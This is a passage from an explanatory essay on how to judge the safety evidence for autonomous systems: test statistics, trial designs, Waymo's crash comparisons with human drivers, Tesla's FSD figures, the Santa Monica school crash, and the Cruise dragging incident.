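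Using evidence in a way that seems cautious doesn't reliably produce a cautious answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately conservative use of them can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The haulage firm would therefore benefit from logging the kind of mistake in each bad route as well as the number of bad routes.

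### How a large test can still mislead

Suppose the planners handle 8,000 ordinary orders, with 2 bad routes per thousand, and 2,000 awkward ones, with 12 per thousand. Their overall rate is 4 per thousand. The firm gives the AI system only ordinary orders, and the system produces 3 bad routes per thousand. That is 25% lower than the planners' overall rate but 50% higher than their rate on ordinary orders. If the firm compares only the overall rates, it will wrongly conclude that the AI system is better, and more data would only make it more confident. It has to compare results on the same kind of order, or weight them to the mix of orders it expects in future.

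The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If the firm's 15,000 clean routes consist of 500 different journeys that the AI system plans identically 30 times each, the firm has run only 500 independent trials. The upper bound is then 60 bad routes per 10,000 instead of 2. Most real cases fall between full independence and exact repetition. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI agents, many test cases derive from the same 76 tasks. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, with all their cases, so that thirty variations on a task did not count as thirty separate pieces of evidence. The effect of dependence on a reliability claim is not always obvious, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to investigate whether assuming independence makes such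 claims too optimistic.

A software update can put the old record out of date. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, warns that any change in the operating environment can do the same. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that even after steady improvement, the latest change may have made the software much worse, and a forecast based on the trend will not reflect this until the next failure.

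Discarding the whole record after every update would be wasteful, however, if the new version is probably at least as safe. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the record an assessor can keep. The old version of a driverless car has covered 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the claim in their earlier example. The further miles needed to make the same claim for the new version depend on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

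| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the assessor started with only a 10% doubt about the old version but now has a 20% doubt about how the new one compares with it. Zhao and colleagues present this reasoning as a formal version of arguments such as the French railway principle GAME. Believing that a system is probably no worse than a trusted one can therefore be a weak starting point.

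Stopping a test when the figures look good also weakens the result. If the firm checks a 2.5% test ten times along the way and stops at the first pass, a system worse by exactly the margin has nearly a 10% chance of passing. Restarting the count after each fault has a similar effect. An AI planner with just over 2 uncaught faults per 10,000 routes fails the firm's standard, but with restarts it will complete 15,000 clean routes in a row after about 95,000 routes on average, in under ten months.

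A firm that updates its system to fix a fault has good reason to start a new count, but each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. The firm should report every attempt and set the dates of any interim checks in advance, with a stricter standard at each check to allow for the repetition.

### Ways to run the comparison

In a randomised trial, the firm would randomly assign each order to the planners or the AI system. With enough orders, this balances the groups even for unrecorded differences, and the firm can observe what happens to the lorries. A large Swedish trial of AI in mammography used this design. But real lorries would follow the AI system's routes before the firm knows whether those routes are safe. If drivers discuss the AI system's mistakes with each other, the firm may also have to randomise whole depots rather than single orders, which leaves far fewer independent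 units.

In a paired design, the planners and the AI system both plan every order, so neither gets more of the difficult ones. Only orders where exactly one of them fails contribute to the difference between their failure rates. With 1% failure rates and a margin of half a percentage point, the firm needs about 6,200 orders in total if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, compared with 12,400 in a trial with separate groups. If half of each side's mistakes are on orders the other also gets wrong, about 3,100 are enough.

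A before-and-after comparison takes less work because the firm already has last year's records, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Kalra and Paddock report that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A company that introduced a useless safety device in 1994 could have credited it with that 37% drop. The firm should at least compare its results with the change over the same period at depots that kept their human planners.

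In shadow mode, the AI system runs on live cases, but only people's decisions are carried out. The system is tested on real floods, late orders and badly written addresses without exposing anyone to its mistakes. This works well where the correct answer doesn't depend on who decides. A weight limit is the same whichever route the lorry takes, so an auditor can check the AI system's unused route against it.

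Testing an AI system on recorded cases works less well for driving, where each action changes what happens next. If the AI system would have turned left where the human driver went straight on, the recording soon stops showing what the system would have faced. Salako and Muhammad describe a related difficulty with a safety monitor that can intervene in a car's driving. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users might have reacted, and the result depends on their model.

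Neither shadow mode nor a paired comparison can measure how many of the AI planner's faults drivers catch, so the designs work better in sequence. The firm could run the AI planner in shadow mode until its failure rate looked acceptable, then randomise a small share of low-risk orders, and increase the share as the record grew. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a version of this by Bishop and colleagues for driverless cars. At each stage, the developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability of getting through a limited future period without a failure, and sets the size of the deployment accordingly, so exposure stays low while the evidence is thin. Some people still bear a risk that nobody has yet measured well, which may be unavoidable. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible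 to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many of them are on the roads.

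## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

When there were hardly any driverless cars on the roads, RAND warned that it might be impossible to gauge their safety until a great many were in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in and around five American cities with nobody at the wheel. That is enough for real crash data to test the argument that driverless cars are no riskier than the human drivers they replace, at least for outcomes more common than death.

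### A positive risk balance before launch

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission to write rules for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 ethical rules. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission found that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do, which it called a positive balance of risk.

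The German finding goes further than GAME, the French railway principle. GAME allows a builder to run a new tram that meets it, whereas a government that accepts the German finding has a duty to promote the new cars. Fewer accidents do not always mean less harm, so the balance also has to weigh crashes by severity.

Before launch there is no fleet record to use, so a developer has to estimate two quantities:

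risk balance = harm from human crashes the system would avoid − harm from new crashes it would cause

One method estimates the first quantity by reconstructing real crashes. Engineers work out the vehicles' paths and speeds, then simulate the crash with the software in place of one driver. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. In the first, replacing a drunk or speeding driver with software that does neither already removes the cause of the crash.

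Neither figure is evidence about the second quantity. A set of crashes by human drivers can't include crashes that only software would cause, such as by misreading a traffic cone. Developers look for those in simulation and supervised driving, which have the weaknesses already described. Waymo also compares its software's responses to sudden hazards with those of a model of an attentive driver.

Waymo has the best evidence for a replacement argument, but it does not treat a positive balance as sufficient for launch. It decides whether a software release is safe enough through an assurance case, whose top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and later uses crash comparisons to check that the process worked. It also cites RAND modelling to argue against waiting for perfection, since deploying a system only slightly safer than people early could prevent more harm than deploying a much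 better one years later.

### Matching human miles to Waymo's miles

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo needs the number of crashes and miles driven for each. Most of the work is in getting the human numbers right.

The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human mileage includes both cars. When a Waymo collides with a human driver, Waymo's mileage includes only its own car. Nationally, people had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look about 75% worse relative to human drivers than it should.

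Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have covered few miles. It then weights the human rate according to where its cars drive within each area.

Weighting the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive can change the result. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, people driving in the same places would average 5.2. A fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than people if compared with 3.2, but better if compared with 5.2. Real differences between places are just as large, with Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San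 Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's relative safety, and the reverse is true if they do a smaller share.

The benchmark also reflects the average driver, with impaired drivers included. Waymo defends this as the way to measure its effect on the status quo, and says that mileage data for unimpaired drivers is lacking. The defence is reasonable, but beating this benchmark does not show that the cars match the careful and competent driver in British law.

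### Crashes that nobody reports

Police never hear about many human crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report theirs to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

Without the adjustment for under-reporting, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower, compared with 82% lower with the adjustment. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so the national estimate could be wrong for any one of them.

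Waymo does not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes when it compares crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury, which probably makes its cars look worse relative to human drivers. For crashes that only damage property, the adjustment would be much larger and less certain. Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one passage and 69.7% in another. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one would raise the human rate by about a third, so comparisons of minor crashes deserve little weight.

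### Waymo's results

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions that injured someone than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%).

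Waymo's latest data release applies the same methods to nearly five times as many miles, up to June 2026. About 92 million miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published figures. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

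| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Head-on crash with an airbag | 13 | 9 | 31% | 68% fewer to 31% more |

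Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the driverless cars' advantage on the first two outcomes. That advantage would disappear only if human drivers were several times safer than their records suggest.

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category once a police report confirms the severity, and classes the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 91%, which is still large.

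The evidence on head-on crashes, which are among the deadliest, is much weaker because chance could easily explain the gap between 9 and 13.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely establish that Waymo was no worse. The national rate also includes rural highways, which are very different from San Francisco streets. The serious-injury result is encouraging, but using it as evidence about deaths assumes that a serious Waymo crash is no more likely to be fatal than a serious human one.

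Waymo also pools data from every version of its software. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so old versions don't dominate the total, but a recent update that made the cars less safe could take a long time to show up in it.

### What researchers outside Waymo found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by motor insurers, also adjusted for the under-reporting of human crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding the missing human crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They classed a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, and as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left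 the scene. Only 22% of the crashes were reportable or might have been.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost identical to Waymo's own figure.

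The results for individual cities agree less well:

| City | IIHS, crashes a person would report | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample. The San Francisco figures are harder to explain. The columns cover different outcomes and periods, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cautions that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If the city's police record few minor crashes, for example, its human drivers will look safer than they are in the IIHS column, and the other column will be much less affected. Anyone quoting a single figure for San Francisco should say which outcome it measures.

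IIHS does not work for Waymo but has some ties to the company. Waymo lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners, and the study relied on mileage data that Waymo volunteered. Other driverless car companies publish no such data, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other companies' driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used early mileage reports to California regulators to compare robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who are arguably the drivers robotaxis replace. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, crashed more often per mile than Waymo did in the same city. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less without a driver, so the exact rates mean little now, but a regulator can't approve one company's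 cars based on another's record.

### What the federal crash reports can support

NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, analysed the reports up to August 2026. It excluded duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was not in control, which reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 incidents.

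Raw totals from these reports can't be compared directly with human crash rates based on police reports. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they include 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes, and about 100 million more by the following June. That works out to about 8 crashes per million miles, more than twice the national human rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles. But 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph, and people seldom call the police about those. NHTSA also relaxed its threshold for minor damage in 2025, so a falling total since then would not show that the cars had improved.

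The reports are more useful for studying which kinds of crash robotaxis have. Jang compared the mix of crash types with that in a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024, a comparison that doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The finding about turning crashes is less certain because it relies on an AI model's reading of the crash descriptions.

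When human drivers have rear-end crashes with each other, they strike another vehicle as often as they are struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. Teoh and colleagues' results count against abrupt braking by the driverless cars as the explanation, since Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of hitting others from behind was 91% lower. Rear-end collisions still account for nearly half the injury crashes in Waymo's latest release, because other kinds of crashes have fallen much further.

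Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and the wording may influence how anyone classifies the crashes. According to contact points recorded separately on the forms, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. Given only the descriptions, the AI model classified it as the striking vehicle in 7 of those crashes. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end comparison. IIHS had people read the descriptions, which may work better, but Teoh and colleagues consider this unsustainable as fleets grow.

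### Empty cars

About half of driverless crashes involve a car with nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it will tend to have fewer injury crashes than a car with a driver, even if it crashes just as often. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap.

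Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole reduction, but it doesn't settle whether to measure crashes against all miles or only miles with a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If half the miles in every city were empty, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, a reduction of 64% instead of 82% compared with people driving themselves.

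Miles driven without passengers also affect total harm. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. If its cars replaced human driving, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile replaced before injury crashes increased. But every extra mile adds some risk when the cars replace bus journeys or make trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

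### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo on studies that count third-party liability claims, in which someone asks the driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. Claim counts don't depend on whether anybody called the police. They also come closer to measuring responsibility than crash counts do, because a driver who is hit while waiting at a red light will rarely face a successful claim.

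In the earlier study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers from the same postcodes, and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, the true bodily-injury rate could still be as high as about 0.8 claims per million miles, because the study covered so few miles. The later study is far more informative because it covered 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims.

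The later study, by Swiss Re and Waymo, also compares Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, because a common objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes fifteen-year-old cars. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% and 90%. Critics cited by Infobae say the comparison with the whole fleet mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo estimates that automatic braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would explain a reduction of roughly 12%, far short of 80%.

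The claims data are not independent of Waymo, because at least three of the six people who wrote the earlier study also wrote Waymo's crash papers. Claims can take years to settle, and someone hit by a robotaxi may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. That willingness would make Waymo look worse, so it can't explain the result. Together with the IIHS study, the claims data make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets.

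Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by Infobae, argues that companies' safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual failures and traffic jams. David Harkey, president of IIHS, accepts that these cars are safer "on a limited scale", but thinks federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Why Tesla's figures are weaker

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches and stays ready to take over. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged and about 0.7 million for a US benchmark. That is an 86% reduction in major collisions per mile, slightly larger than Waymo's headline reduction in injury crashes.

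The two percentages measure different things, because Tesla's figure is for a person and a computer working together. Suppose the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, and the people watching prevent 99 out of 100. Tesla would then record one every 5 million miles, almost exactly what it reports, although the software alone would be fourteen times worse than the human benchmark. The published figure doesn't rule this out. It could support the claim that a driver with FSD is safer than one without it, but not that FSD could replace the driver.

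Even the claim about drivers with FSD needs a better comparison. A national benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, while FSD miles come from fairly new cars on roads where their owners chose to switch it on. Owners may well turn it off in a snowstorm or at a confusing junction, and those difficult miles count as human driving. Tesla also detects collisions from its cars' own data, whereas national statistics come largely from police reports, so the two sources may define a "major" collision differently. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends comparing similar vehicles and drivers, and reporting how often the supervisor has to intervene. Intervention counts would be the most useful addition, although they have the problems already described for disengagements.

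Supervision also carries risk. IIHS notes that the task is monotonous and that many drivers come to trust partial automation too much.

### One crash and an imaginary driver

Fleet statistics can't show whether a person would have avoided a particular crash. To estimate that, Waymo models a driver who is sober, awake and already looking in the right direction when the danger appears, which it calls NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). Engineers put this modeled driver in the robotaxi's position, at the same speed, and calculate when the driver would have reacted and how hard any impact would have been. No real driver is always this attentive, so the standard is more demanding than average human performance.

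On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the street from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

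If the model is right, the difference mattered a great deal, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a driver who started braking only 0.3 seconds after the Waymo did would have hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. Attentive people's reaction times vary by at least that much, yet Waymo gave a single speed rather than a range.

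The model's larger omission is what happened before the girl appeared. It assumes the imaginary driver was going the same speed as the robotaxi, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was about 8:30 in the morning. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

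A short calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over any given distance:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9

Over the distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, it could have stopped completely from 15.9 mph. If it had still been doing 15 mph when the girl came into view at the same distance, it would not have hit her. The same reasoning applies to the attentive human:

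17² − 14² = 93, and √93 ≈ 9.6

A person with slower reactions who had passed the queue at 9 mph would also have stopped in time. The Waymo therefore reacted better than the imaginary driver but may have driven less carefully than a real one who was familiar with school drop-offs.

NHTSA's notice opening its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution in those surroundings, and will examine how the system is meant to behave around schools at such times. In its March account, the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

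Waymo could extend the comparison by also modelling the speed the imaginary driver would choose from the moment the car turned into the street. Waymo would need to know how fast careful people drive past a queue of parents outside a school. It could measure this with a roadside camera in a few mornings.

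## What a lower total can hide

Waymo's low injury rate supports premise 4 of the replacement argument but leaves open premise 5, that the change removes no safeguard and creates no new harm elsewhere. Total harm can fall while some people become less safe, and crash statistics don't cover everything a good driver does.

### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough. Koopman is the safety engineer who criticised companies' safety dashboards, and Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. They set out six criteria and want a driverless car to meet all of them, so an excellent result on one can't make up for failing another.

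Koopman and Widen keep a positive risk balance as the first criterion, but they want self-driving cars compared with human-driven cars that have similar safety equipment. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a car's crashes by 20%, and self-driving software then adds back half of the crashes the braking prevented. The car still crashes less often than older cars without automatic braking, but it would be safer with a person driving it. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

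The second criterion rules out risk transfer, a change in who is harmed. Even if total harm falls, harm to an identifiable group should not rise, especially if the group is vulnerable, such as children, pedestrians or road workers.

Under the third, a computer driver should almost never do anything that would count as negligent in a person, such as running a red light. Courts judge the particular case, so having saved a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide. Koopman and Widen also expect defensive driving. In an example based on a real crash, a robotaxi turns across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the other car will turn off, then stops in that car's lane when it doesn't. The robotaxi could have waited a few seconds, even though the speeding driver may deserve most of the blame.

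The fourth criterion is that carmakers follow the industry's own safety standards, though US law doesn't require them to. This matters most before launch, when nobody can measure a death rate and people have to judge the car partly by how its makers designed and checked it.

The fifth is that no particular behaviour should carry unreasonable risk, whatever the overall record. American regulators already apply this standard. In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and a low overall crash rate would not have excused that behaviour.

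The last criterion covers ethics and equity, including whether companies test immature cars in poor neighbourhoods and who takes the blame when something goes wrong. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the test driver got probation and the company faced no criminal charge, although federal investigators had found profound deficiencies in its safety culture.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the same case with an extreme hypothetical. American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. He thinks the headlines would be about the children, and for good reason. The example counts against the view that only the total matters. But it is partly a prediction about public anger, and public anger doesn't settle whether a country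 should forgo saving 30,000 lives a year.

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

A milder example is harder to judge. Suppose a region replaces its human drivers with AI drivers, and yearly deaths change as follows:

| | Human drivers | AI drivers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 35 | 75% more |
| Everyone else | 80 | 45 | 44% fewer |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20% fewer |

If everyone in the region walked the same amount and rode in cars the same amount, each person's risk would fall by a fifth, and everyone would have reason to welcome the change. But people's habits differ, and someone who never rides in a car faces 75% more risk and gets no added safety in return.

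The replacement argument should be rejected here because the AI drivers kill 15 more pedestrians a year than the 20 who died before. Someone can still defend the AI drivers by arguing that saving 35 other people outweighs those 15 additional deaths, but that is an argument for a trade-off, and its supporters would have to make it to pedestrians, who bear the added risk.

Avoiding the transfer may lead to more deaths overall. Suppose the AI drivers could keep pedestrian deaths at 20 by going more slowly near crossings, but deaths among everyone else would then be 63 instead of 45. The total would be 83 a year, three more than with the transfer. Koopman accepts this kind of result, and would begin with a system that saves "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" but meets the other constraints. Three extra deaths a year may be a fair exchange for not making pedestrians worse off. If the total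 were 98, there would be 18 extra deaths, and far fewer people would agree to that. Koopman and Widen offer no rule for how many extra deaths are acceptable.

A separate "no worse" test for each group would detect the transfer, but it needs much more data. The table uses the non-inferiority formula given earlier, with a margin of a tenth of the human figure and an 80% chance of passing. It assumes the region collects data for the same length of time under each arrangement.

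| Group tested | Deaths a year, human drivers | True deaths a year, AI drivers | Years of data under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 100 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Pedestrians, if their deaths also fall by a fifth | 20 | 16 | 7.9 |
| Pedestrians, if their deaths don't change | 20 | 20 | 79 |

A group with a fifth of the deaths needs five times as much data to prove the same proportional improvement. An AI system that left pedestrians exactly as safe as before would need 79 years to prove it, so a strict rule could keep out a system that makes nobody less safe. With 50 pedestrian injuries for every death, counting injuries would cut the 79 years to 1.6, provided that injuries and deaths change in the same proportion.

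Testing more groups makes it harder for a system to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The regulator could instead approve the system unless the data show that some group is worse off. But even the rise from 20 pedestrian deaths to 35 would be only borderline significant after a year, and a regulator who checked 20 groups at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A workable compromise is to name a few vulnerable groups in advance, require injury data showing that they are no worse off, and monitor the other groups. Waymo's low count of injured pedestrians suggests that its cars don't transfer risk to pedestrians as a whole, but it can't rule out a transfer to a small group such as wheelchair users.

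### Work that nobody recorded

Separate tests still cover only the kinds of harm somebody counts. Crash records, for example, don't include a driver who sees smoke a few streets ahead and takes another road, leaving room for the fire engines.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error and safety, described the underlying mistake in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* "MABA-MABA" refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used to divide up work. These lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over a task while everything else stays the same, which Dekker and Woods call the substitution myth. They argue that automation changes the work itself and gives the people who remain new tasks and new ways to make mistakes.

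*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Other incidents included a car that dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down a street. Nobody could definitively show that the interference had injured anyone, but it delayed and distracted crews. Often the car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation safely. Stopping made the car less likely to crash but increased the risk for whoever was waiting for the fire engine.

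Eleven of the 74 cases were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the busiest emergency services in the country. Harm from delayed ambulances and fire engines would therefore fall partly on people who already had more emergencies.

Koopman and Widen point out that designers have always left some jobs to the driver, such as coping with the unexpected, recognising when conditions are too bad to continue, and fitting in with other traffic. Nobody measured how well people did these jobs, so there is no baseline and premise 1 fails for them. Human drivers block fire engines too, for example, and 74 cases mean little without a figure for human drivers. A fire department could start a baseline by logging every obstruction, whoever was driving, and dividing by miles driven.

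### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

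Cruise (2024) filed two commissioned reports with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Exponent found that just before impact, the sensors used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. The car stopped dragging her only because the software detected a fault from a difference in wheel speeds.

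*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff in Arizona might have replaced some of a driver's judgement, but the car was already moving when they connected. If the wheel fault had not stopped the car, it might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

A count of injury crashes would record this as one crash whether the car stayed still or dragged her. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Regulators had never needed to measure how often drivers get out to look, because they could assume that most would use this safeguard. Some drivers don't, including the Nissan's driver, who fled.

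California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before meetings with officials the day after the crash. In those meetings, several of which had connection problems, Cruise played or tried to play a full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. Cruise's chief executive later resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's silence about the dragging makes it a poor example of a company brought down by one crash, though people sometimes treat it as one.

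### The cost of waiting

If regulators insist on more than a lower total, people may die while developers try to meet the extra requirements. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), estimates how many by comparing two policies, one that allows driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver and one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

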